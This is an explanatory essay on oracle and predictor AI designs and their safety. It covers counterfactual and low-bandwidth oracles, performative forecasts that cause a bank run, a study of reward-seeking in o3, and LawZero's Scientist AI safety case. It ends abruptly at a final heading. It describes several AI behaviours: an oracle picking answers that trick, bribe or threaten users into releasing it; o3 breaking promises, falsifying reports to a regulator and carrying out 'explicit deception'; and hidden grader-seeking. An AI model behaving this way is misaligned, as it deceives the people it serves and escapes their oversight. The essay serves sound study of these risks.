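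### What each of them conceded

Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best approach, and that one that never rewrote its own code would avoid one part of the difficulty. But he denied that this approach was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it, or that it would make specialists in AI safety unnecessary. He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's permission, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for anyone to approve them.

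Karnofsky conceded more. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring the institute's worries, and guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. Karnofsky (2016) reports in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he no longer believed this. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he had not seen any AI researchers use his argument, even in response to a widely read book about the risks. He also gives two technical reasons for changing his mind. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and modern neural networks make it very hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

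The chatbots of the early 2020s proved him partly right. They could discuss almost anything without taking any action, so broad ability evidently doesn't require an agent. But they lacked the feature that was supposed to make tools safe, a readable list of options with a score beside each. A language model computes its answer from billions of learned numbers, and a user who asks for its reasons gets more text from the same process.

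### Bostrom's four types

*Superintelligence* (2014), a widely read book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares four forms that a very capable AI might take. The last column of the table illustrates them with a bank in trouble.

| Type | What it does | What it might do about the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Estimate the chance that the bank fails |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Rescue the bank when told to, then stop |
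| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for commands | Manage the whole financial system |
| Tool | Runs as ordinary software, with no design for pursuing goals | Rank rescue plans by their predicted cost |

The difference between a genie and a sovereign is smaller than it looks, because a single command can be as far-reaching as any goal. Developers can isolate an oracle more thoroughly, since only its answers have to get out, and it needs a less complete understanding of what people want. But an oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions, and it offers little protection if they ask foolish ones.

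Bostrom uses "tool" to mean a system without goals, but "tool AI" more commonly means any system that leaves the decisions to a person. Karnofsky meant a system that fits both definitions. He complained that other writers imagined an oracle as a hostile agent locked in a box, whereas his tool would have no motives to restrain.

Bostrom answered that a powerful search can produce dangerous results even if the software has no motives. He describes an experiment in which researchers used an automated search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, which seemed essential. The search found a circuit that worked. The researchers eventually discovered that it was acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to rule out. That circuit was harmless, but a plan for a national economy could exploit a similar gap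 in the instructions given to the search. *Tools versus agents* points out that in some cases the best-scoring plan might be to build an agent.

How much this matters depends on how easily people can check the answer. Bostrom notes that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. If an oracle gives the two prime factors of a huge number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. A mathematical proof in a form that software can check is nearly as easy to verify. But a medical treatment takes years of trials to check, and those trials mostly reveal the side effects that someone thought to measure. People can fully test a plan to reform a country's banks only by carrying it out.

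### Answers chosen for their effect on the reader

An oracle has a reason to influence its users if its goals conflict with theirs. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined various ways of controlling such an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give a simple model of this worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle receives a question and chooses one answer from a list. At least one of the answers would eventually lead users to release the oracle, perhaps because the answer contains a trick, a bribe or a threat. Once free, the oracle could give itself the maximum possible reward, so an oracle that is good enough at maximising reward will choose that answer whatever the question was.

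Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe with an extremely capable and hostile oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. Nobody knows whether any sentence would persuade a careful engineer to release an AI, but their paper mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the engineer, and the "oracle" persuaded the "engineer" to release it surprisingly often.

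Forecasts are a more ordinary case, because an oracle can gain from influencing people even if it is only trying to be accurate.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the chance that it comes true. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. If the estimate is below 0.5, readers stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.10. If it is 0.5 or more, many rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 0.95.

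The developers train the oracle to be accurate. They count a run as 1 and no run as 0, subtract the announced chance from the result, and square the difference. Smaller errors earn more reward. If the oracle announces *p* and the true chance is then *q*, the expected error is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
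| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0900 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1300 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.1700 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.95 are both self-consistent, because each becomes accurate once readers have seen it. But 0.95 has about half the expected error, so an oracle that has learned to maximise its reward will announce 0.95 and cause the run.

The oracle does this without lying or intending harm. An honest forecast has an expected error of *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when *q* is 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. Rewarding accuracy therefore also rewards making the world more predictable, regardless of what depositors lose. If calm readers had reduced the chance of a run to 0.02, the calm forecast would have had an expected error of only 0.0196, and the oracle would have announced it instead.

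This can happen only if the developers score forecasts that people have read and those forecasts can influence the outcome. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, and most forecasts about banks go unnoticed. The worry is greatest for an oracle that many people trust, which is also the kind that would be most useful.

### Can better scoring fix it?

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. McCarthy stated that assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

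Without that assumption, the oracle may not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied cases where the forecast has a steady, moderate influence. Suppose that the true chance of a run is now 0.225 plus a quarter of whatever the oracle announces. Only one announcement is self-consistent:

0.225 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.30

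Its expected error is 0.21. If the oracle announces 0.20 instead, the true chance is 0.275 and the expected error is 0.205, so the false forecast scores better. Understating the danger makes a run a little less likely and the outcome a little more predictable, which lowers the expected error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it. In this example, the gap between the forecast and the truth equals the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half (0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075), so an oracle with little influence can gain only by being slightly wrong.

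Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, under which honesty is the only best policy for ordinary forecasts, rewards dishonesty in some cases where the forecast influences the outcome. If the influence is smooth but otherwise arbitrary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. Forecasts in these toy models probably have much more influence than most real ones, so the result shows that sizeable errors are possible, not that they are common.

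When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any such rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained this way may be much worse at forecasting in the range where accuracy is rewarded little. When there are three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

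These special rules also don't determine which self-consistent forecast the oracle gives. In the first bank example, a developer could choose a rule that favours 0.10 over 0.95, but only by deciding in advance that a run is bad and building that into the score. This is easy for a bank run, but doing it for an oracle that answers thousands of questions about politics and medicine brings back Yudkowsky's problem of specifying "good".

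Other proposals change more than the formula. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Another approach trains the oracle to adjust its forecast to the world as it stands, without rewarding it for how the forecast changes the world. In the first bank example, if the oracle starts by announcing 0.30, the true chance is 0.10, so it moves to 0.10 and stays there. If it starts at 0.60, it moves to 0.95 and stays there. In both cases the oracle ends up honest and hasn't picked its answer to make the world easier to predict, but what happens to the depositors depends on where training happened to start. Consequence-invariance generalizes this idea by requiring that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers.

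A developer can also ask for conditional forecasts, the subject of the 2025 paper. An oracle might put the chance of a bank run at 2% if the central bank guarantees deposits and 40% if it doesn't. If the forecast affects depositors only by influencing the central bank, publishing it changes neither probability. But the oracle can still score better by steering the central bank, because developers can score only the forecast for the decision the bank makes. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an expert who advises a decision maker can be better off mispredicting for this reason. One proposed remedy is for the decision maker to choose at random some of the time, but few central banks would agree to that.

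### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke had proposed a different solution in 2017, which is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. It works like this:

1. A person asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random process decides whether to hide the answer for good. This happens only rarely, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure.
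4. After an erasure, the automatic system waits for the real result, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, and gives the oracle its reward.
5. If there is no erasure, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score for answering *o* when the true value is *F*. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever it says, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. If the answer is erased, it can't manipulate anyone because nobody reads it. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where its answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has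 no influence on the reward.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.10 if the newspaper prints no forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.10, readers stay calm, and the forecast is correct. Now suppose the bank is weaker, and the chance of a run with no printed forecast is 0.60. The oracle forecasts 0.60, readers panic, and the true chance rises to 0.95. The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run, but its forecast can still cause one.

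Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the resulting inaccuracy in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. The only prediction that would have come true when published was 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), and nothing in the network's training favored that answer.

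A counterfactual oracle's forecasts can prove inaccurate once people act on them, which is an advantage when the forecasts are warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to turn out false because someone prevents the harm. If the oracle gives a weak bank a 0.60 chance of a run and regulators quietly rescue the bank, the forecast was useful even though no run happened. An oracle scored on what actually happened would lose reward for the same warning.

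The design has several drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so training will be slow if these happen once in every hundred questions and each takes three months to resolve. After an erasure, people have to do without the answer, and they must not ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

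The largest drawback is that the oracle can't learn to give advice. Its reward depends on what happens when nobody reads the answer, but advice is valuable only if someone follows it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is erased. People can arrange that for one drug trial, but not for every plan a government might consider. So the design suits forecasts of events that would happen regardless, but does little for the planning Karnofsky had in mind.

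*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses to choose its answer, so people never have to give up a real answer. But the oracle's accuracy then depends on how well that model predicts a situation the developers never create, so they have fewer chances to catch errors.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The developers write a list of answers they are confident are safe, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, which seems very unlikely to persuade an engineer to release it.

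Developers can reward such an oracle for what happens after people act on its answer. Suppose the list contains 11 companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. The reward could be (11 − rank)/10, so that picking the best company earns 1 and picking the worst earns 0. An oracle like this can even give some kinds of advice. To choose between research projects, a funder could support both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective. A counterfactual oracle could not learn to give this kind of advice.

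A short list of allowed answers doesn't prevent performative prediction, however. Any sensible list for the bank would include both "run" and "no run", and the oracle could still cause a run by answering "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The bank question fails this test because announcing a run changes the best answer from "no run" to "run". It may be hard to know in advance which questions pass, since that requires predicting how people will react.

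The list also limits what the oracle can contribute. It can choose among 32 drug candidates that chemists have already thought of, but it can't propose a new one or explain its choice. A choice from 32 options carries 5 bits of information, and the developers can't simply get more by asking again. If they want one of 1,024 possible answers, they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each half would be safe, but the combination might not be, and two oracles that both stood to gain from being released could cooperate to produce a dangerous answer. To prevent this, the developers must check and reward the first oracle's half before they run the second, which works only for questions that break into separately checkable parts. For the same reason, a single oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many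 harmless ones.

Both designs assume that the oracle's only goal is to get the reward its developers have defined for the current question. Neither includes a method for training a system to have only that goal. If Bengio is right that today's models learn to imitate people with goals before they are trained with rewards, an oracle could finish training with goals that extend beyond a single question. A reward of zero would then not stop it from trying to influence its readers. Restricting it to a short list of safe answers would still limit what it could do, whatever its goals.

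## Predictors trained to have no goals

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles have the goal of earning a reward, and most of the design work goes into ensuring that they can't earn it by manipulating people. A more ambitious approach is to build a highly capable system that has no goals and so has nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Developers don't write goals into a neural network, which acquires any goals it has during training, so they can't build such a system just by leaving goals out.

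### Where unintended goals could come from

In explaining the 2026 incidents, Bengio names two sources of unintended goals, imitation and reinforcement learning. On imitation, *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the Montreal non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, cites an Anthropic finding that training a model on text about undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way.

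Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it. This habit earns reward on nearly every training task, so training strengthens it even where the developers wanted something else.

A network might also develop its own search process, which considers possible outputs and picks the one that scores best on some internal measure. Nobody chooses this measure, and it only has to produce good results during training. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right because that had always led to the coin in training. So a network can learn a different aim from the one its developers rewarded. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent used search, and there is less evidence about learned search than about imitation and reward.

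A developer could deal with imitation by changing the training text, and could avoid reinforcement learning. Learned search is harder to rule out, because it could help a network with almost any difficult task, including prediction.

### What reinforcement learning did to o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 had learned to pursue its grader's approval. This is hard to measure because a model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Writing a prompt that puts the two in conflict doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise it as a test.

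The researchers instead changed what the model had learned about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards one thing and someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In one set the grader favours single quotation marks in computer code and the leadership favours double ones.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
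3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy did what its own documents had the grader reward, the model was following the grader.

The documents must describe a grader and users with opposite preferences. If they mentioned only that the grader prefers single quotation marks, a helpful model might reasonably infer that users do too.

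To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four stages of an o3 training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader's taste in code, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early stages to the late ones. The results changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

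Besides quotation marks, which are harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can then finish its work only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

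| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of what the grader rewarded grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. In one run, the model from late in training called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning and carried it out anyway.

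The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did little to make it less honest. Its behaviour changed because it learned that honesty was rewarded, and a model that is honest for that reason may stop being honest when nobody is grading it.

These results come from a model without the safety training that OpenAI's products receive, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly, to include any model whose behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, whether it treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. A model can meet this definition without having a secret long-term plan. Still, the study shows that reinforcement learning strengthened an aim the developers never chose, across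 quite different tasks.

Training a model to exploit flaws in its grader seems to strengthen the same aim. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained this way. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Reading a model's written reasoning won't always reveal this. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, that activity showed signs of attention to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned.

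### The case for pure prediction

If reinforcement learning is the main source of the danger, a model trained only to predict should be much safer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued for this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which proposed treating a language model as a predictor and asking it what text would appear under chosen conditions, such as what a careful research team would write after a year's work on a problem. They thought a model was more likely to learn prediction than some other goal that looked similar in training, because prediction is a simple objective. They considered this approach the safest known way to get work from a model at human level or slightly above.

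They also saw a serious danger in asking a good predictor for a brilliant paper from the year 2040. It may predict that the most likely author is an AI, perhaps a hostile one, and write what that AI would write. The text would then be shaped by the AI's goals, even though the predictor has none of its own.

The o3 results give this view some support, since the unwanted trait grew during reinforcement learning. But at every stage the researchers tested, the model had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that a pure predictor would lack the trait. They also don't help with the problem of the hostile author, which arises because the model predicts what someone would write. One way to avoid this problem is to have the model predict what is true instead.

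### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in February 2025 and called it Scientist AI. Bengio founded LawZero four months later to develop it. The system is meant to make predictions without having goals of its own, just as a good theory of crime can be used to predict a bank robbery but has no goal of getting money. *The Scientist AI*, a white paper that LawZero published in February 2026, divides agency into the actions open to a system, how far it pursues goals, and its intelligence. The design limits the system's actions and pursuit of goals, and tries to preserve its intelligence.

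The formal safety case followed in July. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how such a system should work and try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. The system has a data-labelling stage, a predictor, an "explainer" and a guardrail.

#### Labelling the text

The first stage turns raw text into statements that are definitely true or false. Most of them record who said what. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said hello. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements go in as plain facts.

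Scientist AI is supposed to learn why someone would write what the Flat Earth Society writes, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate such writing when the context calls for it. If this works, the predictor will treat text by people with goals as evidence about those people and have no reason to adopt their goals. LawZero would have to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate.

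#### The predictor

The predictor takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability one gets by starting with an initial estimate and adjusting it correctly for all the evidence. Each piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the statement is true ÷ chance of it if the statement is false)

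A predictor can estimate the probability that a new drug lowers blood pressure even if its data contain only two claims about the drug, one from the manufacturer and one from an independent laboratory. If 20% of similar drugs work, the odds start at 0.25. The manufacturer then announces that the drug works. Manufacturers would announce this 90% of the time for a drug that works and 60% of the time for one that doesn't, so the odds rise only to 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. The laboratory then reports the same thing, which it would do 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. This raises the odds to 0.375 × 8 = 3, a probability of 75%.

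No computer can do this exactly for every statement about the world, so the neural network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the target honest because it depends on the initial estimates and the data, not on what will happen once someone hears the answer, but an answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong.

#### The explainer

Quick estimates from a neural network can be unreliable, so a second trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes that might affect the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close for repairs next year. The explainer proposes that its bearings are corroded. The predictor gives this a probability of 0.7, and estimates that the bridge has a 0.9 chance of closing if the bearings are corroded and 0.2 if they aren't. The overall probability of closure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In practice the system would average over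 several sets of proposed causes, and it could show them to the user as its reasons.

The one fixed rule is that whenever someone in the data makes a claim, the explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible causes of their making it. The predictor therefore has to estimate whether the drug works, as well as who says it does.

#### The guardrail

A scaffold queries the predictor and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it has the predictor estimate how likely a specified harm is if the user gets the answer and if the user doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

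The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If an answer raises the chance of harm from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, and any cautious threshold would block it. Small increases are harder to handle. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would release an answer that raised the log-odds by 0.05, which is about a 5% increase in the odds. If a hundred such answers contributed to the same harm and their increases in log-odds added up, they would multiply its odds by nearly 150. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable result, and say that anyone who deploys the system must check for this separately.

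In the hierarchy of controls, the guardrail counts as a guard because it prevents harm only while people leave it in place. Developers make the substitution when they train the predictor to have no goals.

### Consequence-invariance

Removing imitation isn't enough, because a predictor could still have an incentive to make its predictions come true, which is what led the oracle to cause a bank run. In LawZero's example, a footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup result correctly can predict a defeat and then play badly.

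Consequence-invariance, the rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers, is meant to remove this incentive. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data collected beforehand. They must not adjust it based on how its published answers turned out, or try several versions saved during training on the public and keep the one with the best record. If the effects of its answers later become known, developers can include them in the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

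The rule still allows a predictor to learn about consequences. It can learn from old cases that a warning about a weak bank tends to frighten depositors, and it can report this when asked, but training never rewards it for frightening them.

This rule would be hard for a company to follow, because developers normally release a product, see what users like, and keep the changes that worked. Even if nobody trained the predictor on user ratings, choosing designs by their success with customers would bring back some of the same pressure.

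Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Roughly, if two sets of futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them must make no difference to training. They illustrate it with a counter on a number line, which moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. Every such announcement is correct, so an honest predictor can still steer the counter. For example, it could hold the counter near 5 by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

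The symmetry requirement protects against some targets but not others. Left and right are mirror images here, so a symmetric predictor that pushes the counter right from +3 must push it left from −3. It therefore can't hold the counter near 5, which would require pushing right from both positions. But it could hold the counter near 0 by pushing left from +3 and right from −3.

The safety case requires only the training process to have this symmetry, because random errors in the finished predictor would break it. This makes the guarantee weaker, since the predictor could still favour a particular future by accident even though training doesn't push it towards one. The rest of the argument is meant to show that a harmful accident is very unlikely.

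### The bound on dangerous predictors

The developers first specify a harm, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

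Both terms rely on sorting all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Predictors in the same band are about equally good overall.

Before training, a network's internal numbers are random. Some fraction of the random networks in each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.

C_bad is an upper limit on how much training multiplies the fraction of dangerous networks in any band. For example, if one in a billion random networks in a band is dangerous, and one in a million trained networks in the same band is dangerous, training has multiplied the fraction by 1,000.

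Here is the bound with invented numbers:

| R_shell | C_bad | The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 | One in a billion |
| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1, which is true of any probability |

The proof takes only a few lines because the definition of C_bad already contains most of the conclusion. The proof's usefulness depends on whether the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either of them in practice.

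#### Is R_shell small?

The argument that it is small applies to harms that no single wrong answer could cause. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. To let this happen, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each user as safe, which is 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

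Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The number shouldn't reassure anyone much, because errors can share a cause. A predictor that had learned to classify flattery as harmless would make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 10^−4, and with a C_bad of 1,000 the bound would be at least 10%.

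An appendix makes the argument geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million questions and 1,000 of them matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, those 1,000 receive 0.1% of the total squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they receive at least twice that, the appendix's formula implies that fewer than one in 10^84 predictors would be dangerous. But the errors of real networks are not equally likely in every direction, because one internal feature can affect thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues say the result can fail if the errors that matter for the harm lie in directions where networks vary easily.

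#### Is C_bad small?

Nothing in consequence-invariant training deliberately favors dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. This argument is reasonable for harms unrelated to predicting well, but weaker if danger accompanies a trait that improves prediction. Suppose networks with an internal search process predict better, so training produces many more of them than random chance would, and suppose these networks are also more often dangerous. C_bad could then be enormous even though nobody had rewarded anything harmful.

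LawZero's public announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is more confident. It says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the dishonesty needed to cause serious harm would also make the predictor less accurate. That is true in principle, but 10,000 bad answers among a billion questions would hardly change its average accuracy. The safety case therefore requires questions about harm to make up at least a fixed share of training. This should help with the kinds of harm the developers thought to include.

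A simpler argument in another appendix avoids C_bad altogether, so it holds even if C_bad is not small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, so this guardrail would be safe if one that used the true posterior would be. But the argument does not cover the imperfect predictors that people could actually build with limited computing power, and the bound is needed for those.

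### What the safety case leaves out

The argument covers one hazard, a predictor that develops harmful aims of its own. It doesn't cover:

- misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with honest answers
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- agents that someone builds around the predictor
- questions written to trick the system
- data that someone has deliberately selected or planted to steer the result
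- several predictors that interact with one another

It also measures safety against the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is dangerous, an ideal predictor will classify it as safe, and so will the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues say what the labels must achieve but give no complete algorithm for producing them. Someone still has to build software that can separate measurements from claims in an enormous body of text. Each time the software mislabelled a claim as a measurement, it would present a person's opinion as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare and suggest checks on data quality, but nobody knows how rare they would be at the scale of the internet.

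Developers must also decide which harms the guardrail should look for. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that the guardrail's definition only has to filter the answers of a predictor that isn't optimising to get round it. Using the definition this way is better than giving it to an agent as a goal, but only if the predictor has turned out as intended.

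### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues state several objections in their own words and answer them. Critics might argue some of these objections more forcefully.

#### Predictors that model themselves

A predictor that models the world well enough will also model its own place in it. It could predict how people will react to each possible answer, which is what a manipulator needs to know. If accuracy became a lasting goal, the predictor would have the same reasons as other goal-directed systems to protect itself and gain resources.

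Proponents reply that the predictor learns to treat its own answers as if someone else had set them. It can estimate what would happen if the newspaper printed 10% or 95%, but neither estimate affects its training. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

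This is a good answer to the worry about incentives, since the training never rewards manipulation. But any good model of human behaviour will still contain knowledge of how to manipulate people, so the design's safety depends on its claim that no unintended aim will arise to use that knowledge.

#### Knowledge that the predictor doesn't report

A network may internally detect that a plan is dangerous and still output a low probability of harm. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", and it threatens any safety argument that relies on honest answers.

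Scientist AI is supposed to reduce the problem by putting its hidden causes into words. The predictor has to give each cause a probability, and these probabilities have to be consistent with one another and lead to the final answer. A false explanation that sounded good would usually make the probabilities inconsistent and raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain information that it never puts into words. They argue that their bound also covers this case, since hidden knowledge does serious harm only if it leads to many coordinated errors.

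#### Goals learned by accident

The network might still develop an internal search process with an aim of its own, even though nothing in training rewards that aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that causing harm takes the same rare pattern of coordinated errors, whether they come from a hidden planner or from ordinary inaccuracy.

The argument is probably most open to doubt where it assumes that the errors are unrelated. Unrelated errors are very unlikely to be coordinated, but if the network contained a planner whose goal was to make the guardrail fail, that planner would produce all 10,000 misjudgements. Counting the ways in which errors can be arranged doesn't tell us how often training on prediction produces such planners. A network that predicts people well has to represent how they plan, which is some reason for worry. But there is also some reason for optimism, because representing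 other people's plans is different from having one, and a planner that pursued its own aim would have to lower the accuracy that training rewards.

#### Truth that turns into popular opinion

Outside mathematics and some parts of science, nearly all the training data would record what people said. The predictor might therefore learn to treat "the drug works" as meaning "people tend to say that the drug works", and would then predict people's opinions about the drug instead of whether it works.

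Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to settle on the real meaning of a statement because that meaning explains more. If the drug does work, that one fact accounts for the laboratory's measurements, the doctors' letters and the patients' lower blood pressure. Treating these as things people happened to say would require a separate explanation for each. This argument is persuasive for drugs, where many of the reports trace back to measurements, but less so for subjects in which most writers have copied the same mistake and few have measured anything. The safety case treats this point as an assumption and suggests ways to test it, such as checking whether the answers stay the same when someone translates or rewords a question.

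### No working version yet

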